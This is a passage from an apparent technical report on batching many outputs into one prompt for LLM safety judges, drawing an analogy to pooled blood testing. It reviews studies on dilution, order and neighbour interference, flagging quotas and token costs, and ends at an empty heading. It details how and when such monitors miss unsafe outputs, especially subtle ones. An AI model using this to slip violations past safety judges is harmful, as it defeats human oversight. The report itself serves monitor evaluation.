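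Now take a test that is as fallible as the judge in the running example, with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.99, and suppose that dilution is stronger, with d = 0.1. For a pool of 32 with one positive sample, the formula gives

0.01 + 0.89 × (1/32)^0.1 = 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.707 = 0.64.

The infected person's own sample must then also test positive, which happens with probability 0.9. The laboratory therefore finds about 58 of 100 infected people and misses 42. Without dilution, it would miss 19. The table below, calculated here from the formula, gives the same figures for other pool sizes and for the fitted exponent.

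| Pool size k | Pool sensitivity, d = 0.0455 | Missed out of 100, two stages | Pool sensitivity, d = 0.1 | Missed out of 100, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 | 26 | 0.73 | 34 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 31 | 0.64 | 42 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 34 | 0.57 | 49 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 38 | 0.50 | 55 |

Sensitivity falls gradually as the pool grows, with no size at which the test suddenly stops working. At d = 0.1, each doubling of the pool multiplies the second term of the formula by 0.93. A laboratory that has measured the sensitivity at two or three pool sizes can make a reasonable guess about the others.

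### What a prompt could dilute

Batching doesn't mix the outputs in a prompt, so each one stays intact. If anything, the prompt resembles the pool with adjusted volumes, where the single positive was as easy to detect as before.

Batching still changes the judge's task. At a batch size of 32, the prompt has 18,000 tokens instead of 2,500, and a single unsafe output makes up 1/32 of the material to judge instead of all of it. If the developer wants item-level verdicts, the judge also has to write 32 of them. Each of these changes could cause context dilution, a rise in the miss rate as the prompt fills up.

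The remedy depends on which of them matters. If length is the problem, the developer could shorten the instructions or split up long outputs. If the problem is the low share of unsafe outputs, a lightweight filter that removes obviously safe ones would help. A judge that struggles to write many verdicts might do better if the prompt asked only for a list of violations. But an experiment that only increases k changes all three at once, so separating their effects takes a more careful design.

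### The share of harmful items

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, came closest to a dilution experiment on safety. They drew sentences from three collections of social media posts and Wikipedia comments, labelled for hate speech, offensive language or toxicity. They numbered the sentences, put them in one prompt and asked the judge model for the numbers of the harmful ones. The judges were open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), and each setting had 128 random draws.

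In one experiment, researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed, for instance at 10, and added harmless ones up to a total of 200. Recall, the share of harmful sentences that the judge finds, fell as the number of harmless sentences grew. Precision also fell, but this is weaker evidence because precision drops whenever harmful items become rarer.

This experiment holds the number of harmful sentences constant, but the added sentences also make the prompt longer and give the judge more to assess, so it is a less clean test of dilution than Ghorbanpour and Fraser consider it. Another of their experiments isolates the harmful share better, by keeping the prompt at a set length, from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and varying the share between 5% and 50%. At every length, recall rose with the share while the total number of sentences barely changed. The result held for all three models, and for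 Qwen2.5 and Mistral it also held in prompts of up to 30,000 tokens.

At least part of this is probably a change in the judge's threshold rather than a failure to notice harmful sentences. When the models were given one sentence at a time, they flagged far too many. Llama 3 flagged 71% of the sentences in the hate speech collection, where only 38% were hateful, and the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of 60%. In long prompts, the models flagged close to the right number of sentences, but often the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps the model estimate how many sentences are harmful but doesn't provide enough evidence to identify them. A developer who wants fewer false alarms might welcome that change, but someone trying to find all 100 unsafe outputs would miss more of them.

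Answer format also confounds the comparison between single sentences and long lists, because the single-sentence prompt required a yes or no and the long one required a list of numbers. Comparisons among the long prompts don't have this problem.

Implicit harm was harder to detect than explicit harm, both in single sentences and in lists. When judging single sentences from a balanced sample, Qwen2.5 detected 87% of the explicitly offensive ones but only 59% of the implicitly offensive ones. Implicit harm may be the closest counterpart to a weakly positive blood sample, but the experiment used only one prompt length and one proportion of harmful sentences, so it doesn't show whether added text reduces detection of implicit harm more than of explicit harm. If it does, an average would understate how much batching raises the miss rate on the hardest outputs, much as the overall figure of 99.26%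 for HIV is well above the 88% for recent infections.

*Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence of dilution, finding that models' internal signals of harm weaken as harmless items are added to a batch that contains a harmful one.

### Length and the number of verdicts

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested whether accuracy falls because the prompt is longer or because the model has more questions to answer. They had eight commercial models classify tweets in batches of 25 and varied the number of questions each model answered about every tweet. With 25 questions instead of one, seven of the models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 percentage points of accuracy, and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. When the researchers cut the questions to four and added background reading on content moderation to keep the prompt as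 long as before, accuracy returned to the level of an ordinary four-question prompt.

Giving the models more work hurt their performance in this test, but adding text alone did not. The test was fairly mild, since the padding lengthened the instructions from about 2,300 tokens to 5,700 and the models could ignore it. A batch of 32 outputs adds 15,500 tokens, and the judge has to assess every output. The extra work was also of a different kind, because answering 25 different questions about a tweet requires switching between definitions, while a safety judge applies the same rule each time.

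*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also asked judges to apply several criteria in one call, and accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the smaller of its two judges, became more likely to mark a criterion as met, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Such a shift will produce more misses if the judge is asked whether an output is safe, and fewer if it is asked whether the output breaks the rule.

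*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026), a larger study, concludes that the number of items matters more than the length of the context. The researchers gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had classified correctly one at a time. Performance declined slightly up to between 20 and 100 items and later collapsed, with success rates below 20% at 2,000.

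However, they counted an answer as correct only if the total was exactly right, and that score falls as items are added even if the judge gets no worse. Suppose a model classifies each item correctly 99.9% of the time, whatever the batch size. It would classify every item correctly in 95% of attempts with 50 items, 82% with 200, and 14% with 2,000. The real decline in the score would be somewhat slower, because opposite errors can cancel in a total. This scoring also makes the number of items look more harmful relative to length, because each added item is another chance to fail and added length is not. The study is a good warning against asking a judge how many outputs in a batch are unsafe, but it is much weaker evidence that item-level miss rates rise.

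The share of harmful items has the clearest effect of its own, at least in small models. The number of verdicts probably matters too, mostly when the verdicts are complicated. The evidence is weakest for an effect of length alone, though none of these studies tested it with a long prompt full of text that needed judging.

### Sensitivity against batch size

When choosing k, the overall curve matters more than its cause. The best measurements of sensitivity come from medicine. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) had four models screen 790 abstracts, 93 of them relevant, for a review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. Each prompt contained between 1 and 790 abstracts, and the model had to return a table with a verdict and a one-sentence reason for each abstract. The researchers ran every combination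 of model and batch size ten times.

GPT-5 mini found 99% of the relevant abstracts in batches of 100, 88% in batches of 200 and 48% in batches of 400, where it missed about 48 of the 93. Its specificity also fell, from at least 96% to 92%, although the 92% figure is uncertain. This suggests a real loss of ability, since a judge that had only become stricter would have made fewer false inclusions. The context window probably wasn't full, because GPT-5 mini accepts 400,000 tokens, or 1,000 for each of 400 abstracts.

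The other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 99% at every batch size below 790 and 98% with all 790 abstracts in one prompt. GPT-5 found 95% when given abstracts one at a time and between 97% and 99% in batches of up to 200, but it failed to return a usable table at 400. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 85% with abstracts given one at a time to 98% in batches of 200.

Dilution could not produce an improvement, so the other abstracts must have helped. One likely reason is the prompt's instruction to include further publications from a trial that the model had already included. The 93 relevant references report on at most 53 trials, and a model given one abstract at a time can't follow that instruction. A batch may also show the model what a typical abstract looks like.

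All ten runs used the same order of abstracts, so the narrow confidence intervals mostly reflect how much a model's output varies when the same batch is repeated. They don't show how the results would change if the abstracts were divided differently. Fagerberg and colleagues also excluded runs that had no valid output after several attempts, which makes models near their limit look better than they are.

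Pipal and colleagues tested more models but measured accuracy. They used 3,962 expert-labelled tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six of the eight models stayed within 2 percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy up to a batch size of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, and the Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points at 1,000. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano dropped sharply from 250 tweets upwards, losing 27 to 36 points, partly because software could no longer read their answers.

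The averages hide differences between tasks. Most models lost 5 to 9 points by a batch size of 1,000 when deciding whether a tweet was relevant, a yes-or-no question and the task most similar to a safety verdict. Several models became more accurate at sorting tweets into six topics. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) also found that batching can improve topic classification. With GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, some larger batch size was more accurate than one text per call in more than half of the prompt designs, though accuracy had declined significantly at 1,000 texts.

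### Where the collapse comes

The batch size at which accuracy falls depends on the task and the model. Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3 in batches of 1 to 64. Accuracy was nearly stable below about 16 items for sorting news by topic and below about 8 for school mathematics problems, then dropped sharply. The 4-billion-parameter version lost the most accuracy, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions lost less. A batch of 32, the optimal pool size in the running example, would be past the stable range for both tasks.

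Detailed judging can fail with even fewer items per prompt. In *BatchGEMBA*, Larionov and Eger (2025) asked models to find and classify the errors in translations, then compared the scores with human ratings. For GPT-4o, the correlation fell from 0.61 with one translation per prompt to 0.34 with two, and was close to zero with 16. GPT-4o is an old model and the task required a complicated answer for each item, so these figures are a poor guide to how well a current model would do on a yes-or-no safety check. They may be more relevant to a judge that must quote the offending passage and name the category.

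Some batches fail because the response is unusable, not because the verdicts are wrong. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, put ten political texts in each prompt. Averaged over 34 tasks, the five local models' F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) changed little, by between −0.023 and +0.010. But Gemma 4 26B gave unusable responses for 72% of items on one task, and in a separate check GPT-5.5 did so for 68% of items on another. With one text per call, the failure rate across all models was 0.064%. A developer can resubmit failed batches, so they cause misses only if the software treats an unreadable verdict as a pass.

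GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all tested in the spring of 2026, were among the newest models in these experiments. There seem to be no published curves for later models. Those models will probably tolerate larger batches, judging by the gap between small and large models in most of the studies, but GPT-5.5's failure at ten items is a reason to test each new model rather than assume this.

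### A slope and a cliff

The Burns-Mauro formula doesn't fit these curves. Apart from its small false-alarm term, it multiplies sensitivity by the same factor each time the group doubles. But GPT-5 mini's sensitivity fell by 11% when the batch grew from 100 to 200 abstracts and by 45% when it grew from 200 to 400. Fitting the first drop would require a d of about 0.17, and fitting the second about 0.87. No permitted value of d fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, because sensitivity can't rise with k in the formula.

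Because of this difference in shape, a developer can't use a judge's sensitivity at a batch size of 100 to predict its sensitivity at 400, whereas a laboratory can learn a good deal about a pool of 50 from measurements on pools of 5 and 10, since the same physical process is at work in all of them. A developer who stays well below the cliff may lose almost no sensitivity by batching, though, while a laboratory whose test follows the formula loses some as soon as it pools two samples.

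Ghorbanpour and Fraser's gradual decline looks more like the slope. Small models may decline gradually, while large ones hold steady and then drop sharply. The difference could also come from the tasks, since hate speech is more ambiguous than eligibility for a clinical trial. No study has varied both the judge and the ambiguity of the rule while measuring miss rates on unsafe text, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

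### From abstracts to unsafe outputs

Screening abstracts resembles safety judging in that the reviewer wants to find every relevant abstract, as the developer wants to find every unsafe output, and the model gives a separate verdict on each item. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 show that a strong model can screen dozens of abstracts at once without missing more of the relevant ones. Batching therefore doesn't inevitably raise the miss rate in the way that mixing blood samples lowers the concentration. The wide spread between models should also carry over to safety judging, so a developer needs to measure m(k) for the particular judge they use.

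The actual miss rates are unlikely to carry over, mainly because relevant abstracts made up 11.8% of the collection, so a batch of 32 contained nearly four on average. In the running example, 97% of batches of 32 contain no unsafe output, and nearly all the others contain just one, which is about 3% of the batch. That share is below the 5% at which Ghorbanpour and Fraser measured their lowest recall in the fixed-length experiment.

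Researchers also don't write abstracts to hide that they report a clinical trial, whereas many unsafe outputs come from adversarial prompts, and the harm in them can be hard to recognise even when each output is judged alone. Fagerberg and colleagues can't rule out that the models had already seen the review's decisions, because earlier versions of the review came out before the models' training ended. They argue that this should matter little for comparisons between batch sizes, which is plausible, but a model that has memorised the answer can rely less on the text of a long prompt.

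The accuracy figures are even harder to transfer. In Pipal and colleagues' relevance task, 59% of tweets were relevant, so a 2-point loss of accuracy made up entirely of new misses would raise the miss rate by about 3.4 points. In the running example, a judge that went from missing 10 unsafe outputs to missing all 100 would lose only 0.09 points of accuracy. Accuracy that stays within 2 points therefore doesn't show that a judge still catches rare violations.

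There is little direct evidence on harm. Xie and Alanwar had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge social media comments and grade short answers in batches of 25. They measured AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. AUROC for batched judging differed from AUROC for single-item judging by between −0.033 and +0.010, although many individual verdicts changed depending on the other items in the batch. But AUROC doesn't depend on the judge's threshold for flagging an item, so it can stay the same while the judge flags less and misses more. That may have happened in an earlier study they cite, where GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches.

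A developer could measure the effect by judging a set of known unsafe outputs singly, then placing each one at a random position among 31 safe outputs and judging the batch. With about 350 unsafe outputs in each condition, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15% would be twice its standard error, according to a calculation made here that assumes separate samples for the two conditions. A third condition would keep all 32 outputs in the prompt but ask for a verdict on only one of them. If the extra misses disappeared, the cause would be the number of verdicts. If they remained, the cause would be the length of the prompt or the rarity of unsafe material in it.

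## Interference between outputs in one batch

The experiment described above would measure a judge's average miss rate in batches of 32. Whether the judge catches a particular unsafe output may also depend on which 31 other outputs share its prompt, and an average can hide this.

### Separability

Xie and Alanwar describe an item's context by its slot (its place in the prompt), its neighbours (the other items in the batch) and the order of those neighbours. A separable judge gives each item the same verdict in every context. This requires only consistency, so even a judge that passes every output is separable.

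A formula shows where a model that writes its verdicts from left to right can fail this condition. If x stands for all the texts in the prompt and y₁ to y_k for the verdicts, the model produces the verdicts with probability

P(y₁, …, y_k | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_k | x, y₁, …, y_(k−1)).

The verdict on output 17 can therefore depend on the other 31 texts and on the 16 verdicts already written. Xie and Alanwar call these the text channel and the verdict channel, but a model may learn during training to ignore both.

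### New batches, different decisions

Xie and Alanwar tested separability on three tasks with 2,000 items each. Judges rated social media comments for harm on a five-level scale, graded short answers to science questions, and predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews from their text. A cut-off on each scale turned the ratings into yes-or-no decisions. On the harm scale, the judge flagged any comment it rated as an insult or harassment aimed at a person, or worse. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated every item alone and in three random partitions of each task's items into 80 batches of 25.

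Almost any change to a prompt flips a few borderline decisions, so the experiment needed baselines. Xie and Alanwar renamed the items' identifiers and reworded the instruction. They also ran the same prompts one at a time to measure the rounding noise from sharing a processor.

Randomly regrouping the outputs into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions on the harm and grading tasks. The most disruptive baseline for each model and task changed only 4.2% to 8.4%, and rounding noise alone changed 0.5% to 2.1%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were steadier, but their decisions still depended on the batching. Regrouping changed 6% to 15% of their decisions, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for the most disruptive baseline.

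One student had correctly written that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B graded the answer correct when judging it alone, partially correct in two random batches, and correct in a third. It gave each grade a probability of at least 85%, so its confidence didn't indicate that the grade would change. This happened even though the prompt stated that each answer is graded on its own, so that instruction isn't enough to make a judge separable.

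Smaller batches reduce interference only a little. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions on harm and grading differed from the decisions made when each item was judged alone. With 50 items, 12% to 23% differed. A developer who cuts the batch size from 50 to 5 would send the instructions ten times as often and still have most of the interference.

### Stable accuracy, different errors

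The usual accuracy checks would hardly have shown these changes, because AUROC, which measures how well a judge ranks items, stayed almost the same for the five smaller models.

A simple identity shows how this is possible. Let e_A and e_B be the shares of items that the judge gets wrong in two partitions, and e_AB the share that it gets wrong in both. The share of decisions that differ between the partitions is then

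F = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB.

Suppose the judge in the running example misses 10 of the 100 unsafe outputs in each of two partitions. If it misses the same 10 both times, the verdicts on the unsafe outputs stay the same, but if it misses 10 entirely different ones the second time, 20 verdicts change. Either way the miss rate is 10%, so a developer who measures only the miss rate can't tell whether the misses depend on the particular outputs or on how they were divided up.

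Verdicts also change most often for items that score near the cut-off. Xie and Alanwar model each verdict as a score that either exceeds a cut-off or doesn't. If the cut-off is at the median and the context accounts for 1% of the variance in scores, moving an item to a new context changes 4.5% of verdicts. If the context accounts for 10%, it changes 14.4%. The number of changed verdicts grows with the square root of the context's share of the variance, while the loss in AUROC grows in proportion to that share, so a small context effect is much easier to see in the verdicts than in AUROC.

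The figures of 11% to 22% can't apply across all outputs in the running example, because its judge flags only about 1.1% of them. Even if the judge flagged entirely different outputs under two partitions, only about 2.2% of all verdicts would differ. The judges on the harm task flagged around half of the comments, so a much larger share of their verdicts could change. The important figure for the running example is how many of the 100 unsafe outputs change their verdict, and no published experiment has measured that at such a low prevalence.

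### Order, slot and neighbours

Xie and Alanwar tested four changes separately to find out which part of the context matters. They reordered the neighbours while keeping the item in its slot, reordered the whole batch, gave the item new neighbours in the same slot, and drew a new partition, which changes the neighbours, their order and the item's slot.

A new partition changed 14.9% of Qwen3-8B's decisions on harm, and reordering the whole batch changed 12.8%. The difference of 2.1 points, or 14% of the changes under a new partition, is the effect of having different neighbours. By the same method, the slot accounts for 12%. The order of the neighbours accounts for 69%, including a small amount of rounding noise, and the remaining few percent come from particular combinations of slot and neighbours.

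The pattern was similar for all five models on harm and grading. Order accounted for 62% to 80% of the changed decisions, slot for 5% to 17%, and the choice of neighbours for at most 14%. The last estimate is the least certain. The measure Xie and Alanwar had chosen in advance for it overstated the effect because it gave too much weight to the first slot. In a more precise follow-up with nine orders of each batch, the choice of neighbours accounted for 11% to 22% of the variation in the underlying scores, and the effect was clearly above zero for every model on both tasks.

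Carefully choosing which outputs to judge together would leave most of the interference in place, because the same outputs can get different verdicts in a different order. Judging the batch repeatedly in new orders can average out part of the interference, but not the part that comes from the other outputs in the batch.

Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, found a similar dependence on order in models that score search results 20 to a prompt. Five models trained for the task ranked almost equally well. But when the researchers reshuffled the candidates, the sets of documents above the cut-off overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 would mean identical sets. No prompt change they tried removed this dependence. Training a model to give each document the same score in different orders reduced but did not eliminate it, and did not lower ranking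 quality.

### Texts and earlier verdicts

When Xie and Alanwar kept an item in place and reordered the others, its decision changed 4.0% of the time in the first slot and about 10% to 12% of the time in the other slots they examined. The first slot may be more stable because the model writes that verdict before any other. But the first item also has no other text before it in the prompt, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two channels.

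Xie and Alanwar tested the effects of earlier verdicts and neighbouring texts separately. They placed 200 target items per task in the thirteenth slot and, separately, in the last. They stopped the model just before it wrote the target's rating, changed either the earlier verdicts or the neighbours' texts, and recorded the probability of each possible rating.

Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on harm and grading, replacing only the texts changed 9% to 26%, and replacing both changed 9% to 22%. The two effects are therefore not additive, possibly because replacing only one leaves verdicts that don't match the texts, and this mismatch can itself affect the model's decisions.

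The content of the earlier verdicts also mattered. Lowering each of them by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions, whereas inserting the verdicts the model gives the same neighbouring outputs when it judges them alone changed 2% to 12%. An early mistake in a batch could therefore affect later verdicts.

Two results suggest that interference does not come only through the verdict channel, so asking about each output in a separate call would not be enough if all the outputs stayed in the prompt. Frohmann and colleagues put a placeholder in the position of each grade and read the scores from a single pass. Their models wrote no verdicts, but order still mattered. Xie and Alanwar also tested a closed moderation model that answers about each comment separately while 16 comments share the context. Compared with judging one comment per request, this changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions on two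 Chinese test sets, while repeating the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%.

Interference also occurs when a model judges outputs one after another in a single conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 similar questions with their answers. With the earlier questions present, the most common answer changed in 15.3% of cases overall and in about 11% for forum comments. Some of these changes are due to chance, because each case rests on ten randomly sampled answers, and the study had no repeated baseline to show how many. Fifty earlier questions had about the same average effect as five.

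### What a change in the flagged share means

Batching can also make a judge flag more or less overall. The table shows Xie and Alanwar's results on harm for eight models.

| Model | Flagged alone | Flagged in batches of 25 | AUROC, alone to batched | Decisions changed by a new partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 60% | 0.781 to 0.777 | 13.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49% | 31% | 0.827 to 0.835 | 13.0% |
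| Granite-3.3-8B | 59% | 43% | 0.824 to 0.834 | 15.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 48% | 48% | 0.805 to 0.772 | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% | 61% | 0.793 to 0.804 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 50% | 0.760 to 0.815 | 14.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54% | 45% | 0.837 to 0.869 | 8.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 66% | 49% | 0.800 to 0.857 | 11.1% |

Five of the eight models flagged much less in batches. GLM-4-9B flagged the same share as before, but regrouping the outputs into different batches changed more of its decisions than any other model's in the table. A model can therefore flag the same share overall even when its verdicts on individual outputs depend on how they are batched.

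The share of outputs that Gemma-4-E4B flagged fell from 49% to 31%, which could reflect fewer correct flags, fewer false alarms, or both. The drop therefore doesn't show whether its miss rate rose sharply. In the running example, the judge raises 1,089 flags, 999 of them false. If batching reduced the flags by the same proportion, to about 690, the judge could still catch all 90 unsafe outputs that it caught before. It could also miss all 90 with only an 8% fall in flags.

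AUROC, which measures how well the judge ranks comments, narrows this down a little. If the judge ranks the comments as before but now needs a higher score to flag one, it will miss at least as many harmful comments, and probably more. The increase is the number of harmful comments between the old cut-off and the new one. Xie and Alanwar's human labels mark hate speech, but the judge was supposed to flag personal insults as well, so some of the comments that Gemma-4-E4B stopped flagging may have been insults not labelled as positive.

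The larger models' apparent improvement may partly reflect ties in their ratings of single comments. When they rated comments alone, they put 36% to 52% of them on the same level, which lowers AUROC. With a finer score, calculated from the probabilities of all five levels, AUROC changed by only −0.023 to +0.012 across harm and grading.

Changing the cut-off can correct part of the shift. For Gemma-4-E4B and Granite on harm, batch and single-item judging still disagreed after averaging over many batches. Setting the cut-off so that both flagged the same number of comments removed about half of that disagreement. The other half was specific to particular comments, so a cut-off shared by all comments cannot remove it.

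### Contrast with the neighbours

A judge might rate an output by comparing it with its neighbours, so that a mildly harmful text looks worse among harmless ones and better among terrible ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested this on the relevance of search results. They placed either irrelevant or highly relevant documents before the same four or eight fairly relevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave the fairly relevant documents lower scores when highly relevant ones came first. The 70-billion-parameter version did the same in the shortest batches, but showed no significant difference in longer ones and slightly reversed the effect in the longest.

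In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the contrast in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 by telling the judge to adopt a particular personality. Some personalities helped, but which ones depended on the model. The study didn't check accuracy, and a judge that gave every document the same score would show no contrast.

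If safety judges behave this way, contrast would mostly help in the running example. In a random batch of 32, an unsafe output has a 97% chance of having only safe neighbours, so it would stand out. Contrast would do harm when a blatant violation makes a subtle one in the same batch look acceptable. This would be rare in random batches, but common if one user's outputs arrive together and the developer fills batches in order of arrival. Safety judges may not behave this way, however, because these models are old and relevance is a matter of degree, while a clear safety rule may not be.

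### A pull towards the middle

A related possibility is that judges tend to label a certain share of every batch as positive. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini to screen 6,642 abstracts for five software engineering reviews, either one at a time or in batches of 20. The share of relevant abstracts ranged from 2.9% to 53%.

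Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5 mini's. The next table shows how many percentage points batching added to or subtracted from the share of abstracts each model included.

| Relevant abstracts | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
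| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama included more abstracts in all four reviews where relevant ones were rare, and far fewer in the balanced review. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may tend towards including an intermediate share of each batch. Telling the models the true share of relevant abstracts didn't correct this. Llama made the same decisions on all 6,642 batched abstracts whether or not it had that information.

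The main evidence for a pull in both directions is the drop in the only balanced review. That review may differ from the others in more than its share of relevant abstracts, such as in the clarity of its criteria. The experiment also used one arrangement of batches and was run only once, so chance could explain part of the pattern. GPT-5 mini's results barely changed in the three reviews with the fewest relevant abstracts, so they offer little support for an upward pull when positives are rare.

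Chen, Liu and colleagues' experiment is better controlled and gives some support to the idea of a quota, because a judge with a quota would also mark down later documents after many relevant ones. But the results on harm fit poorly with a single quota shared by all models. Gemma-4-E4B fell from 49% to 31%, while GLM-4-9B stayed at 48% and Qwen3-4B rose from 58% to 60%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's small models flagged far too many sentences when judging them one at a time, but close to the right number in long lists. If judges do have a quota, it probably depends on the model and the task.

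An upward pull would mainly cause false alarms in the running example. If the judge flagged one output in every batch of 32, it would raise 3,125 flags, at least 3,025 of them false. Llama's shifts of 3.5 to 10.5 points would add 3,500 to 10,500 flags.

The miss rate could even fall. In the review where 3.5% of abstracts were relevant, batching led Llama to include 101 abstracts that it had excluded before, 29 of them correctly. Overall, 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse, which implies that Llama also excluded 13 relevant abstracts that it had included before. It therefore found a net 16 more of the 71 relevant abstracts, which lowered its miss rate by about 23 points but added 72 false alarms. A quota would cause misses mainly in batches with many unsafe outputs, where the judge might stop flagging too early.

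### A second positive in a blood pool

In a blood pool, a second positive sample can only make the pool easier to detect as positive, because it adds virus to the mixture and nothing in the other samples cancels it out. *Modified Dorfman procedure for pool tests with dilution* (2020) models a pool's sensitivity as falling with pool size and rising with the number of positive samples. *Statistical Modeling for Practical Pooled Testing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) similarly finds that dilution causes a substantial loss only when a single sample in the pool is positive.

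The Burns-Mauro formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. With the values used earlier for a fallible test (Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.99 and d = 0.1), a pool of 32 with one positive sample tests positive 64% of the time. Two positive samples raise this to 68%, and ten raise it to 80%.

Barak and colleagues benefited from this when they pooled samples in order of arrival. More than a quarter of their positive pools contained at least two positive samples, which saved tests and revealed weak positives.

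The same policy could make a judge miss more unsafe outputs. If one user produces ten unsafe outputs in a row, filling batches in order of arrival puts most or all of them in the same prompt. The repetition might help the judge recognise the pattern, as a batch of abstracts apparently helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. But contrast or a quota might lead it to pass some of the ten. A laboratory knows the direction of the effect in advance, but a developer has to measure it, for instance by judging the same unsafe output in batches with zero, one, five and ten other unsafe outputs.

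### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

Interference was much weaker on Xie and Alanwar's third task, star ratings. A new partition changed 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions, compared with 1.3% to 2.2% for the most disruptive baseline. The judges changed the star rating of 16% to 21% of reviews, but usually to a neighbouring one on the same side of the cut-off, such as from five stars to four.

This is probably because the task is easy. The judges' ratings had an AUROC of 0.96 against the customers' actual ratings, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on harm and grading, and few reviews were close to the cut-off. Similarly, Temkit found that earlier questions shifted answers about twice as much on items where the model had been very uncertain as on items where it had always given the same answer.

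For safety judging, this suggests that a blatant violation will usually get the same verdict in any batch, while the verdict on a subtle one may depend on the other outputs in the batch and their order. Even when judges see outputs one at a time, they are most likely to miss the subtle violations.

Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt, but these items are hard to identify. On harm and grading, verdicts changed between partitions 14% to 38% of the time for items the judge was unsure about when it saw them alone, and 6% to 21% of the time for items it was sure about. A developer who judged only the uncertain items singly would therefore leave many unstable verdicts in the batches, and would first have to judge every item singly to find the uncertain ones.

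## The optimal batch size when cost is counted in tokens

Dorfman's best pool size, 1/√p, assumes that a test costs the same however many samples it covers. A judge call costs more as the batch grows, because the judge reads every output and the provider bills for every token the judge reads. The formulas and figures below were derived for this report unless a source is credited.

### Shared instructions, separate outputs

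A call with k outputs contains S + kL tokens, so the cost per output is

S/k + L.

The number of tokens used per output falls steadily as k grows but never reaches L, the length of one output, because the outputs in a batch share only the instructions. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 500 per output, judging singly uses 2,500 tokens per output, a batch of 32 uses 563, and a batch of 100 uses 520. A batch of 32 therefore achieves 97% of the most that batching can save. It reduces token use by 77%, whereas a laboratory using pools of the same size would save 94% of its tests. Pipal and colleagues saved more than 80% of token costs at a batch size of 25, but they were classifying tweets, which are short compared with the instructions.

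*Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments* (Yeh, Wong and Zhou, 2025) uses a cost of this form for blood testing. A test on x people costs q₀ + q₁x, where q₀ is the cost of the assay and q₁ the cost of enrolling one person. A test with a constant price is the special case q₁ = 0. For a judge, q₀ is S and q₁ is L. The paper's optimal group sizes don't carry over to judging, because they are meant for estimating the prevalence and the test's error rates, not for finding the infected people.

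The formula fits measured bills well. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) reports the cost of one job with GPT-3.5 at five batch sizes, from $7.00 at 10 items per prompt to $3.40 at 50. A cost of $2.60 + $44/k reproduces all five figures to within 10 cents. But the share of items without any prediction rose from 2.9% to 41.5%, mostly between 40 and 50 items per prompt. The paper calls 50 the cheapest size because it had the lowest bill, but 40 cost less per usable prediction. Dividing the bill by the share of items that received a prediction gives $4.02 at 40 and $5.81 at 50. GPT-3.5 had a small context window, so newer models should reach this limit at much larger batch sizes.

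Pricing can also limit batch size. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume tasks such as classification, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones. In the running example, 196 outputs make a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Adding one more output raises the rate for the whole prompt to $0.50, so each output costs as much as 2,551 tokens at the lower rate, slightly more than judging it alone.

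### Dorfman's second stage in tokens

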